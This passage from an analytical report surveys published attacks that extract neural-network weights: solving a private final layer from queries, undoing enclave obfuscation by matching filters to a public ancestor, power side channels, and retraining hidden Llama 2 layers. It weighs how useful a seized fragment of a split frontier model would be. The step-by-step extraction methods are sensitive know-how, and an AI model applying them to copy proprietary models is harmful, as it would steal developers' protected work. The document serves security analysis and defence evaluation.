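These are the closest anyone has come to recovering the hidden layers of a language model from queries, but no public service lets customers send vectors to a single feed-forward network. Shi and Fu say the main unsolved step is working out that network's responses from the model's final output.

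Attention is another obstacle because it multiplies quantities computed from different tokens. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how to recover attention weights from outputs, but in a simplified setting that they say has no immediate practical implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention with several heads, which real transformers use.

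The inputs are also a problem. To measure a slope or a curvature, the attacker has to move the input by a tiny amount, about 0.01 per coordinate for Hasan and Vassilev. A customer of a language model can only choose among tokens, each of which corresponds to one fixed vector. Replacing one token with another changes the input by a large amount, and the customer can't submit anything in between.

Rounding makes small changes harder to measure, because the attacker subtracts nearly equal numbers. Hasan and Vassilev's method initially failed on rounded and noisy outputs, but taking larger steps restored most of its accuracy. Shi and Fu had less success at finding exact weights. When a Qwen network ran in the 16-bit format in which its weights are stored, the copy's median error was 4.6 per cent, and only 2.19 per cent of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly. Such weights could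 still be useful for a functional copy, but they are far from an exact one.

The number of queries also rises quickly with network size. Hasan and Vassilev's curvature measurement takes 2*d*² + 1 queries for a hidden dimension of *d*. At Llama 2 70B's dimension of 8,192, that would be 134 million queries for each layer, even with direct access to the layer's feed-forward network. Shi and Fu's method for gated networks used 9.9 to 28.5 million queries per network in a much smaller model. They estimate that this would take between 27 hours and 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

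### What a seized first stage would save

Liu and colleagues attacked the same network of eight 16-neuron layers in two ways, which gives some idea of how much known early layers help. When they gave the attacker the correct earlier layers for each layer it attacked, it recovered at least 93 per cent of the effective weights in every layer after the third. When the attacker had to use its own recovered layers, small numerical errors built up, and the attack stopped at layer 7 after recovering 12 of its 16 neurons. A state with the genuine early layers would therefore avoid these errors, at least until it started building on layers it had recovered itself.

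Knowing the early layers would save much less work. In the attack that stopped at layer 7, the first two layers accounted for only about a tenth of the time spent recovering weights up to sign, because deeper layers take longer. In Ito and colleagues' six-layer attack, nearly all of the 106 billion queries went on finding bends caused by neurons throughout the network, and the state would still need to find the bends from the layers it did not have. Knowing the early layers also would not let it recover what Liu and colleagues call unreachable weights. These affect the output for some inputs, but the neuron they feed into has no bend where they play a part, so the attacker can never measure them.

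Seizing a later stage would help less. A state that seized site 2 would first have to recover layers 1 to 20 without any known layers to start from, then match the recovered layers to the coordinates of the seized ones. The published attacks avoid this matching step because the attacker solves for each new layer using the recovered version of the one before.

With a real transformer, a state that held site 1 would know the vectors entering layer 21 but could not choose them freely, except perhaps if the partners kept running the model across all four sites and still accepted vectors from site 1. Hasan and Vassilev mention that split deployments might give attackers direct access to part of a model. Even if the state could choose the vectors, it would see only the combined effect of 60 layers, and no published method can separate out one layer's contribution.

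## Fine-tuned models with part of their weights exposed

In experiments on smaller models, researchers have given attackers some of a model's real weights and query access to the full model, and in several cases the stolen copy came close to the original. Most of these models were fine-tuned, meaning the developer took a model that someone else had trained and published, then trained it further on private data for a narrower task.

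The attacker can also download the published model from which the target was fine-tuned and use its weights in place of the missing ones.

### Solving for a single private layer

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on text classifiers, which sort sentences into a few categories such as positive and negative. In each classifier, a public encoder (a transformer such as Google's BERT) turned the sentence into a vector *y*, and a small private layer turned *y* into one logit per category, *z* = *Ay* + *b*. The attacker wanted to recover the matrix *A* and the vector *b*.

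In the simplest case, the developer had frozen the encoder, leaving its weights as published and training only the last layer. The attacker can then run the same encoder at home and calculate *y* for any sentence. Sending the sentence to the classifier gives *z*. The attacker collects the results for many sentences in one equation:

(*b*, *A*) *Y* = *Z*

Each column of *Y* holds a 1 followed by the vector for one sentence, and the same column of *Z* holds that sentence's logits. If the vectors have *n* entries, *n* + 1 sentences are almost always enough to determine *A* and *b*. Using more sentences and taking the best fit reduces the effect of rounding errors.

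If the interface returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the attacker subtracts the first category's log-probability from each of the others, which cancels the constant by which they differ from the logits. The solution then gives each category's weights relative to the first's, which is enough to reproduce all the probabilities.

A made-up classifier with two categories and vectors of length two shows how little work this takes:

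| Sentence | Vector *y* (the attacker calculates it) | Difference between the two log-probabilities (from the query) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

The difference in the last column equals *a*₁*y*₁ + *a*₂*y*₂ + *b*, with three unknowns. Subtracting the first row from the third gives *a*₂ = −1, and subtracting the second from the third gives *a*₁ = 2. The first row then gives *b* = 0.5.

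BERT-base has vectors of 768 entries, so a two-category classifier built on it has 769 unknowns. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues sent 769 sentences to such a classifier, and their copy then gave the same label as the original for every sentence in the validation set.

The attacker only has to know the vectors that enter the last layer, whereas most attacks on small networks require choosing exact inputs and changing them in tiny steps. Ordinary sentences are enough, so the developer cannot easily tell the attack from normal use. Because the attacker can calculate these vectors, the attack also avoids the unknown matrix *G* that limited Carlini and colleagues.

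A state that had every part of Llama 2 70B except *W* could recover *W* in the same way, given complete log-probabilities for slightly more than 8,192 positions of text, but *W* is only 0.38 per cent of the weights. The missing share is even smaller in the classifier attack, where the private layer has about 1,500 weights and BERT-base has some 110 million.

### When the encoder has changed as well

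Classifiers built on a frozen encoder perform poorly, so developers who want good results usually fine-tune the whole model. The attacker's public encoder then produces vectors that only approximate the real ones. The next table gives the results for BERT-base on two standard tests. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative, and in MNLI it identifies which of three relations holds between two sentences.

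| Test | Encoder | Accuracy of the target | Queries | Copy agrees with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | frozen | 75% | 769 | 100% |
| SST-2 | fine-tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| MNLI | frozen | 43% | 1,536 | 100% |
| MNLI | fine-tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

The attack's perfect results are for models that were barely useful. On MNLI, the model with a frozen encoder was right only 43 per cent of the time, when random guessing would be right a third of the time. Once the developer had fine-tuned the encoder, the classifier became useful and the attack nearly failed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Agreement was 100 per cent for a frozen encoder and fell as the learning rate rose.

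They then tried a hybrid attack, which first distils a copy of the whole classifier, starting from the public encoder and training on the target's probabilities. The copy's encoder is now closer to the private one, so the attacker uses it to calculate the vectors, solves the equation again, and replaces the copy's last layer with the solution. This needs no new queries because the attacker reuses the answers from the first step.

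The hybrid attack helped a little when the query budget was a tenth of the size of the original training data. The researchers compared it with plain distillation on six kinds of encoder and three tests, and it was at least as accurate in 17 of the 18 cases. The largest gain was about three percentage points in accuracy and four in agreement. With only about 1,000 to 1,500 queries, it was usually worse than plain distillation, probably because the distilled encoder was still too different from the real one.

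An attacker rebuilding a large model piece by piece can use exact algebra to solve for a layer if every layer below it is exact. If the layers below are approximations, the attacker has to rely on training, and solving for one more layer adds a few points at best.

### Phone models with some layers in an enclave

The second group of experiments looks more like a seizure, because the attacker holds some private layers and lacks others. Companies that install AI models on customers' phones want to keep the weights secret from those customers. Many processors have a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the device's owner cannot read. But running a whole model there can be 50 times slower than on an ordinary graphics chip, so several research groups proposed keeping only the most sensitive part of the model in the enclave and running the rest unprotected.

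Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, sorted these proposals into five types and attacked one example of each. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker works out the model's architecture from the exposed part and its outputs, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. The attacker copies the exposed private weights over the corresponding weights in the public model. The parts that the enclave protects keep their public values.
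3. The attacker sends images to the model on the phone, records the label it returns for each, and trains the assembled model on these pairs.

The interface returned only the label, not probabilities. The attacker was allowed fewer queries than 1 per cent of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 50,000 training examples each, the limit was fewer than 500 images.

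The table shows the stolen models' accuracy as a multiple of that reached by a black-box attacker, for whom the enclave protected everything. The black-box attacker made the same number of queries and also started from the public model. Each multiple is an average over 12 cases (three networks and four image sets). The last column gives one of the cases, a ResNet18 network that sorts images into 100 categories.

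| What the enclave protects | Scheme attacked | Accuracy relative to black-box | ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 4.28× | 81.6% |
| the last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92× | 70.1% |
| the first four layers | Serdab | 4.03× | 78.0% |
| the largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 3.91× | 74.8% |
| a random 20% of layers | SOTER | 3.76× | 79.3% |
| the non-linear steps, with the exposed weights disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28× | 78.5% |
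| everything | – | 1.00× | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as 3.76 to 3.92 times the black-box baseline, against 4.24 times with all weights exposed. Their detailed figures in the table are slightly worse for the defenders. On average, ShadowNet gave no protection. It disguised the exposed weights by adding random noise and shuffling the filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern). The attackers subtracted pairs of filters to find those where the noise cancelled, then matched each recovered filter to the most similar one in the public model. This put more than 95 per cent of the filters back in the right place.

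Because the black-box attacker also had the public model, the difference between 1 and roughly 4 must come from the exposed private weights. But the ratio is this large in large part because the query budget was under 500 images, or fewer than five for each CIFAR-100 category, and the black-box attacker could learn little from so few. With more queries the gap should narrow. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues distilled a BERT-base classifier without any private weights, their copy's accuracy on MNLI rose from 37.5 per cent after 1,536 queries to 70.6 per cent after 39,270, against 84.6 per cent for the target. A state that could send millions of queries would therefore gain much less from genuine weights than these ratios suggest, at least if it only wanted a capability copy.

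The attack did not always work either. In further tests on CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, ResNet34, the black-box attacker reached 12.1 per cent. Protecting the first four layers limited the thief to 30.9 per cent, and protecting the largest 1 per cent of weights limited it to 14.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, both schemes failed for the same network, and the stolen models exceeded 74 per cent.

In all these schemes the attacker had most of the model rather than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues ran one test relevant to smaller fragments, in which they moved more and more of each network into the enclave until the stolen model was no better than the black-box one. They measured the amount moved as a share of the network's calculations, which is not quite the same as a share of its weights.

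| Order in which layers enter the enclave | Layers left exposed | Average share to protect | Cases where only full protection was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the output backwards | the first ones, as at site 1 | 82% | 8 of 12 |
| from the input forwards | the last ones, as at site 4 | 95% | 11 of 12 |
| at random | scattered | 95% | 10 of 12 |

Even a small exposed part usually gave the attacker some advantage, which is the best published support for the idea that a quarter of the layers would be useful. But the thresholds show only that an advantage remained at that point, and it may have been small. The models were also image classifiers with at most 100 possible answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times over, so small errors have far more chances to build up.

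### Keeping the secret out of the exposed part

Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training a model on private data before dividing it, because every layer has then absorbed something private. Their remedy, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer leaves a public model unchanged, attaches small new pieces to it, and trains only those on the private data. The new pieces stay in the enclave, along with some minor steps of the public model, so everything exposed is already public. Against this design, the stolen model was only 1.23 times as accurate as one stolen with black-box access, and the enclave did about 5 per cent of the calculations on average.

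*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to large language models using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. An international project could hardly use this method for its main training run, because it would have to give the host states layers that contained nothing worth protecting, and its secret is spread across all the layers.

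Other researchers leave the private weights in the open but scramble them, and let the enclave unscramble the results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked five such schemes, and a general form that covers them, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. An attacker who used the scrambled weights as they were did worse than one who ignored them. But the scrambling largely preserved the direction of each column of weights, so the attackers could match the columns to those of the public base model. Their copies then reached 1.45 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 1.46 with all weights exposed. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger scheme that lowers the ratio to 1.00, though they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new scheme.

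### Retraining above layers read from a chip's power use

A host state might also obtain a fragment without opening the machines, if the partners ran the model on protected hardware and the state could measure how much power the chips drew. Qaiss and colleagues simulated this kind of attack. The attacker guesses a weight, calculates the power signal that the guess would produce for thousands of known inputs, and keeps the guess that best matches the measurements. Each recovered weight helps the attacker recover the next, and each recovered layer lets the attacker calculate the inputs to the layer above.

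For VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, about 500 measurements were enough to recover the second layer approximately, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. An attacker with a limited number of measurements gets the first layers right and then fails, and can tell where this happens because the best guess stops standing out from the others. The attacker is left with a fragment much like the one at site 1, with early layers that are genuine (or nearly so) and nothing reliable above them.

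To test how useful such a fragment is, Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, gave the others random starting values, and trained the model on labelled images from CIFAR-10. They measured how many images, up to 50,000, the model needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy. For all three networks they tried, recovering more layers "substantially reduces the required training data". The partly recovered models were also better than a model trained without any stolen weights for designing altered images that fool the original. This advantage shrank as more layers were retrained, until it almost disappeared.

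This is the only experiment on fragments described here that needs no public ancestor, so it is the closest to the seizure of a model trained from scratch. But the attacker retrained on CIFAR-10, the public image set that the target networks had learned to classify, so the data fitted the task perfectly. The labels also came from that set, and the attacker never queried the target during retraining. Nobody has measured whether genuine early layers would save as much when the only teacher is a deployed model that answers in text.

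The power attack is far from practical when the measurements contain noise. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from earlier physical experiments and simulated 12.24 million measurements of a pretrained network, EfficientNet-B0. They exactly recovered 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 per cent in the second. For now, a state that physically controlled a site would do much better to read the weights from memory.

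### What the public ancestor supplies

The ancestor alone does not explain why the enclave attacks worked, because the black-box attacker had it too. The exposed private weights alone may not have been enough either. According to Zhang and colleagues, DarkneTZ and Magnitude tested their schemes against attackers who retrained a model around the exposed part without starting from a pretrained one, and found the protection effective. Li and colleagues report that the models stolen in such tests were generally about as accurate as those from black-box attacks. The comparison is loose, because the designers were testing their own schemes and the attack settings differed. Still, it suggests that the ancestor and the exposed weights help an attacker much more together than separately.

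The reason is probably that a trained layer works only with the kind of input it received in training. Suppose an attacker has genuine layers 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 of a network and fills the gap with random weights. Layer 15 will then receive vectors unlike those it was trained on, and a few hundred queries are far too few to train the missing layers to produce suitable vectors. The ancestor's layers 11 to 14 already produce vectors close to the right ones.

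The ancestor's layers also use the right coordinates. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but seldom reorders the positions of the internal vector, so position 500 in the ancestor generally carries the same kind of information as position 500 in the private model. A state that tried to join the recovered matrix *W̃* to seized layers would have to match these positions, and the ancestor solves that problem for every layer at once. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also needed the ancestor to undo the scrambling, because it gave them an ordered version of the weights to compare with the disordered one.

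The retraining experiment by Qaiss and colleagues fits this explanation. Their attacker had no ancestor and made up for it by using thousands of labelled images, where the enclave attackers needed a few hundred. If the explanation is right, an ancestor substitutes for a large amount of training, and its usefulness depends on how far the private model has moved away from it.

### Whether a frontier model has an ancestor

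No experiment has tested this part of the question, so what follows is reasoning from the cases above.

When a coalition trains a model from scratch, nobody outside the project has an earlier version of the missing layers. A seized site might hold the settings needed to regenerate the random starting weights, but these would probably be of little use, because months of training change a model far more than fine-tuning changes BERT. The state therefore has to build the other 52 billion weights by training.

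A coalition short of computing power might start from an open-weight model, which would then be the ancestor of the project's model. A state that seized site 2 would have the project's actual weights for layers 21 to 40 and older weights for the other 60, all in the same coordinates. This is the same situation as the enclave attack, but with a larger part missing. The state could download the older weights without seizing anything, so the seizure would add only the changes that the project's further training made to those 20 layers.

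A seized earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) would help only if it covered the layers the state lacks. Earlier checkpoints of site 2's layers are just older versions of weights the state already has. The state might get a complete checkpoint if the partners had divided the model only late in training, if somebody had stored a backup of the whole model at the seized site, or if the project had openly released an early version and then continued to train it.

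How much an old checkpoint helps depends on how much training followed it. In the MNLI experiment, three passes over about 393,000 sentence pairs changed BERT-base so much that the attacker's copy, which used the old encoder unchanged, agreed with the target only 44 per cent of the time. Distillation starting from the old encoder recovered much of the lost agreement, but took tens of thousands of queries for a model with 110 million weights. A checkpoint from the last days of pretraining might be nearly as good as the final weights, while one from the first month could be too old to work with the seized layers. Combining old and seized layers might make the model worse than the old checkpoint until the state retrained it.

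A complete checkpoint is also a working model, perhaps a good one. A state that wanted to copy the deployed model's capabilities would gain more from the checkpoint than from the fragment, which it could use to improve the checkpoint.

An open-weight model that only resembles the project's model is a weaker substitute. Two models that started from different random weights generally arrange their internal vectors differently, even if they share an architecture and were trained on similar text. Their hidden dimensions may also differ. The state would have to train a conversion matrix at each point where the seized layers connect to the open-weight model's layers. For site 2 of Llama 2 70B, that means two matrices, with 67 million entries each if the hidden dimensions match, far fewer in total than 52 billion. A bigger problem is that the seized layers might contribute nothing once connected,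 because layers 1 to 20 of another model may not produce the information that layer 21 of this one needs. The open-weight model would be useful mainly as a student for distillation, which the state could do without the fragment.

The state would also have to know whether a candidate really was an ancestor, which can be hard to judge from outputs. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, studied services that combine a public model with a small private adaptation, such as a LoRA. An auditor ran the public model locally and compared its outputs with the service's. The differences often revealed the type of adaptation, even when the auditor's copy of the public model differed slightly from the service's. But a test for such a mismatch did little better than chance, so an outsider could not confirm that it was using the right base model.

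The leak was of limited use for copying the model. Knowing the type of adaptation did not reduce the number of queries needed. Yao and colleagues used that knowledge to build a copy that was 35.6 per cent accurate, while a copy they distilled first and then converted to the same format was 51.7 per cent accurate. When the service returned only labels, the auditor could learn almost nothing about the adaptation.

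A state with a fragment would have a better test than this, because it could compare weights directly. If the weight columns in its 20 layers pointed in nearly the same directions as those in the corresponding layers of an open-weight model, the two models would almost certainly share an ancestor. The comparison takes no queries, so the partners could not prevent it by closing the API after the seizure. They can control whether a match exists. Dividing the final weights between sites protects the model less if one site also stores a complete early checkpoint, or if the project has published an earlier version of the same model.

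## Llama 2 with a few layers hidden from the attacker

Without a public ancestor, a state that held part of a model would have to start the missing layers from random weights. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on language models as large as Llama 2 70B. The researchers gave an attacker most of a model's genuine layers and query access to the whole model, then measured how much of the model's ability the attacker could restore. The result depended mainly on which layers were missing. An attacker who lacked only the last layer restored most of the model's ability, while one who lacked the first layer or two could do no better than guess.

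The group was working on a commercial problem similar to that of the phone models. Customers with private data often want to run a model on their own machines and adapt it, so the developer puts a few layers in secure hardware. The group's design, SOLID, hides the first one or two layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already described this design as SCARA in *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*.

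### How the attacker rebuilt the missing layers

The main experiments covered Llama 2 70B (80 layers), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (32 layers each), Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights, 32 layers) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights, 24 layers). The attacker knew the architecture and had exact copies of the exposed layers. The attacker started the hidden layers from random weights and trained them on 51,000 examples. Half of these came from the auxiliary training questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and half from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

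Huang and colleagues tried three ways of retraining. In the main one, the attacker trained the whole model, so the exposed layers could adapt to the new ones. In another, the attacker trained only the replacements for the hidden layers and left the exposed layers unchanged. In the third, the attacker could also see the vectors that came out of the hidden layers, and trained replacements to reproduce them directly. An attacker can see these vectors in SOLID because the customer's machine needs them to run the rest of the model.

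The group then tested each surrogate on 16 benchmarks, one of which gives two scores, for 17 scores in total. The distillation ratio is the surrogate's score divided by the original's, averaged over the 17. It tests whether the surrogate is a capability copy, not a functional one.

### Missing late layers and missing early layers

These are the distillation ratios, in per cent, when the attacker retrained the whole model:

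| Hidden from the attacker | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last layer | 77.9 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| first layer (7B models) or first two (the others) | 21.9 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| all layers after the sixth | 21.8 | 24.4 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| everything | 22.8 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

The amount hidden does not explain the difference. In a separate test on Llama 2 70B, the ratio was 74.9 per cent with the last two layers hidden and 21.7 per cent with the first two hidden. The two other retraining methods gave similar results on the same model, with ratios of 78.1 and 77.4 per cent when the last layer was hidden and 22.6 and 22.4 per cent when the first two were hidden.

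More data widened the gap between hiding the last layer and hiding the first. On Llama 2 7B, increasing the attack set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent when the last layer was missing, but only from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent when the first layer was missing.

The surrogates kept 74 to 89 per cent of the original models' scores on average, but they lost much more on some tests. With only its last layer missing, the Llama 2 70B surrogate kept 97 per cent of the original's score on MMLU but 80 per cent on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 59 per cent on two programming tests. The Mistral surrogate kept 31 per cent on maths and 40 per cent on programming. So even an attacker with 31 of 32 genuine layers could lose more than half of the model's performance in maths and programming, the abilities that a government might value most.

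The group also hid one layer at a time at different depths (two at a time in Phi-2). The next table gives some of the results as ratios of the average of the 17 scores to the original's average. This method gives somewhat different figures from the first table, so each column should be compared with its own bottom row.

| First hidden layer, counting from 0 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
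| 0 | 30.8 | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| 16 | 36.9 | 28.8 | 72.5 |
| 20 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 71.4 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 42.1 | 77.2 |
| 30 | 86.2 | 64.1 | 87.9 |
| everything hidden | 31.4 | 26.1 | 25.6 |

The boundary between "early" and "late" layers therefore varies between models. Hiding a layer ruined the attack up to about layer 14 in Llama 2 7B and up to about layer 22 in Mistral 7B. In Phi-2, only the first two layers had this effect, and hiding the next two left the attacker with 55.9 per cent. The number of layers does not predict the boundary, since all three models have 32.

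### Six genuine layers and nothing after them

The row for "all layers after the sixth" is the closest match to seizing an early pipeline stage. The attacker held the first six layers of Llama 2 70B and had to build the other 74. The ratio was 21.8 per cent, slightly below the 22.8 per cent the attacker reached with no genuine layers.

Six layers make up 7.5 per cent of Llama 2 70B but a quarter of Phi-1.5, which has 24. The ratio calculated from the published scores for Phi-1.5 is 25.3 per cent with the first six layers exposed and 25.4 per cent with none exposed, so exposing a quarter of the model apparently did not help the attacker.

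This comparison is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues, who took the six-layer arrangement from an older scheme called Split-and-Privatize, also added random noise to the model's logits as extra protection. The noise shifted each logit by 0.5 on average, enough to make a token about 1.6 times more or less likely relative to the others. They did not test six exposed layers without noise. The noise is probably not the main reason the attack failed, since the attacker with no genuine layers got outputs without noise and also failed. But it could have hidden a small benefit from the six layers.

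The group hid either one or two late layers or, depending on the model, 18 to 74 of them, and did not test anything in between. The advantage of missing late layers therefore applies to an attacker who already has nearly the whole model. It does not show that a fragment from the start of the model is more useful than one from the end.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about a simplified transformer. It has infinitely many layers, and each contains only attention. A layer turns the table of token vectors *X*, with one row per token, into

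*X* + *AX*

where *A* is a table of attention weights that determines how much each token takes from each of the others. The weights in each row of *A* add up to one, so *AX* replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all of them. The attacker has every layer exactly right except one, which lies at a fraction *α* of the way through the stack and has the wrong weights.

The theorem says there is a threshold

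*α*\* = log₂(2 / (1 + *β*))

where *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how well attention can preserve the differences between tokens. If the wrong layer comes before this point, almost any error makes the final vectors of all tokens identical, apart from their overall length. The model then can't distinguish one word from another. If the wrong layer comes after the threshold, this need not happen, and the theorem shows that some models escape it.

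The theorem depends on how fast two quantities grow. The average of the token vectors doubles at every layer, because attention adds the average to itself, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + *β*. Suppose a model has 40 layers and *β* = 0.5, and the tokens start with an average of 0 and differ by 1. After 40 layers, the differences can grow to about 11 million. If an error in the first layer shifts the average by 0.01, the remaining 39 layers amplify this shift to about 5.5 billion, 500 times larger than the differences. The same error ten layers from the end grows only to about 10, which has no noticeable effect. The threshold for *β* = 0.5 is *α*\* = 0.415, or around layer 17 of 40.

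This mechanism is plausible, but the published proof has a gap. One of its lemmas holds that every layer exactly doubles the average, whatever its weights. The explanation needs a layer with the wrong weights to be able to shift the average, but the lemma rules this out and implies that the original model would collapse whenever the copy did. The lemma is false in general. For example, if two tokens have values 1 and −1, their average is 0. If both put 90 per cent of their attention on the first token and 10 per cent on the second, attention adds 0.8 to each, so the average becomes 0.8 instead of staying at 0.

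Even a repaired theorem would cover little of the experiment. Real transformers also have feed-forward networks and normalisation steps, which can stop an average from doubling, and the theorem gives no way of calculating *β* for them. It also assumes the other layers stay as they were, whereas the main attack retrained them. Most importantly, "almost any error" means randomly chosen weights would practically never avoid the collapse, but an attacker trains the weights rather than choosing them at random. Training pushes them towards the exceptions, which must include the original weights, since the original model works.

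OPT-350M, an older model with 350 million weights, did not fit the pattern. Hiding its first few layers left the attacker with a ratio of 88.8 per cent, and hiding the middle layers, which were the hardest to replace, still left 81.1 per cent. Even with everything hidden the ratio was 61.1 per cent, because the original model scored little better than guessing on many tests. Huang and colleagues attribute the exception to the model's small size and suggest that their theory may not suit shallow transformers. But depth can't explain it, because OPT-350M and Phi-1.5 both have 24 layers, and hiding the first two in Phi-1.5 reduced the ratio to 35.0 per cent, close to the 33.8 per cent with everything hidden.

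The number of hidden weights fits better. Two layers of OPT-350M hold fewer than 30 million weights, while the single hidden layer of Llama 2 7B holds about 200 million. When the group hid only part of that layer, the attack worked there too:

| Hidden part of the first layer of Llama 2 7B | Distillation ratio |
|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 84.5% |
| 50 million | 65.4% |
| 100 million | 53.7% |
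| 160 million | 54.7% |
| 200 million (the whole layer) | 29.5% |

An attacker who lacked four-fifths of the first layer still kept more than half of the model's ability, so a wrong first layer is probably not always fatal to the attack. The sudden drop in the last row suggests that the training procedure can work when part of the layer is missing but not when all of it is.

### What a ratio of 22 per cent means

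A surrogate with a ratio of 22 per cent sounds about a fifth as good as the original. The raw scores for Llama 2 70B show that it had learnt nothing useful:

| Test | Original | Last two layers hidden | First two hidden | All after the sixth hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, two options | 80.7 | 79.1 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| ARC-easy, four options | 80.4 | 76.3 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 25.2 |
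| MMLU, four options | 63.1 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 24.2 | 23.0 |
| TriviaQA, open questions | 73.5 | 52.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, maths | 53.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the 17 results come from multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, where guessing scores 25 or 50 per cent. A program that guessed at random on those eight and got zero on the other nine would have a distillation ratio of 23.0 per cent on Llama 2 70B. All the failed attacks have ratios at or just below this level.

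This matters most for the six-layer result. The ratio can't distinguish between two surrogates that both guess, even if one is much closer to working than the other. If six genuine layers had halved the further training the attacker needed, the ratio would still have been about 22 per cent, because neither surrogate was close to being able to answer questions. The result shows that six layers were not enough to make this attack work, but it is weak evidence of how much effort they would save in a bigger one.

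The choice of attack data affects the highest scores. Half of the 51,000 examples were practice questions for MMLU, which was also one of the tests. With only its last layer missing, the Llama 2 7B surrogate reached 110 per cent of the original's MMLU score. Recovering that layer perfectly would only have matched the original, so the practice questions probably helped. The larger attack sets added maths problems, programming questions and answers written by GPT-4, and some of the rise to 96.9 per cent may also come from this extra training. Attackers who lacked early layers still scored no better than guessing on MMLU, despite the practice questions.

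### Why the attacks may have failed

A random layer near the start of a model does a lot of damage. The group measured this with a score called distillation difficulty, the surrogate's average error on the attack data before any retraining. They use it to choose which layers to hide, because it takes much less computation than running the attack. Llama 2 7B with a random first layer scored 11.1, even though its other 31 layers were genuine. If the score is the usual cross-entropy error, that is worse than giving all 32,000 tokens the same probability, which would score 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000). With a random layer 30 instead, the score was only 3.1.

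This initial damage closely predicted the final outcome. Across the different hiding places in Llama 2 7B, its correlation with the distillation ratio was −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that their score works, and it does seem to be a good guide to which layers to hide from this attack. But it also suggests that retraining repaired little of the damage, and that the outcome depended mostly on how severe the damage was at the start.

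An attacker could choose a better starting point by setting the missing layer's output weights to zero, so that the layer passes the vectors on unchanged. The layers above would then receive vectors that lacked one correction but contained no random noise. This might not help much with the very first layers, if later ones depend heavily on their corrections. It seems more promising for a missing layer 10 or 14, where starting from random weights also led to failure. All the published attacks started from random weights, so this is untested.

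It is harder to explain why the attack that used the hidden layers' own outputs failed. In Llama 2 70B, the attacker had to learn about 1.7 billion weights in two layers. If the attacker used the same 51,000 examples, at up to 512 tokens each, every token supplied 8,192 target numbers, for a total of up to 125 per unknown weight. Even if most examples were much shorter, this is a lot of information, yet after 30 passes over it the surrogate scored no better than guessing.

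Shi and Fu did much better, but they had important advantages. They had direct access to isolated feed-forward networks and could feed in any vectors they liked, whereas the attacker here saw only the vectors that ordinary text produces and had to learn the attention part as well. Still, the contrast raises the possibility that a better-designed attack would have succeeded, for example by training until the error on the hidden layers' outputs was small enough for the genuine layers to use them. Small errors may matter much more at this point if errors grow roughly as the theorem suggests.

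### How far the result can be trusted

Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers the hidden early layers of a large language model, or an independent replication of these experiments with a larger budget. Support for the claim comes from closely related papers. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions* (2024), a forerunner with a similar theorem, also reported that hiding one early layer of Llama 2 7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. It covered three architectures and three benchmarks.

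A defence that has survived only its designers' attacks may still be weak. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, studied a different scheme, TaylorMLP, which publishes a model's feed-forward weights in an altered form. The altered model gives the right answers but runs up to eight times more slowly, and the scheme is secure only if the alteration is hard to undo. Yang and colleagues undid it and recovered the original weights. They argue that such schemes need precise definitions of security, and two of their proposed definitions apply only to attackers whose computing stays below a stated limit. Without a limit, they point out, an attacker could distil the released model into a faster one.

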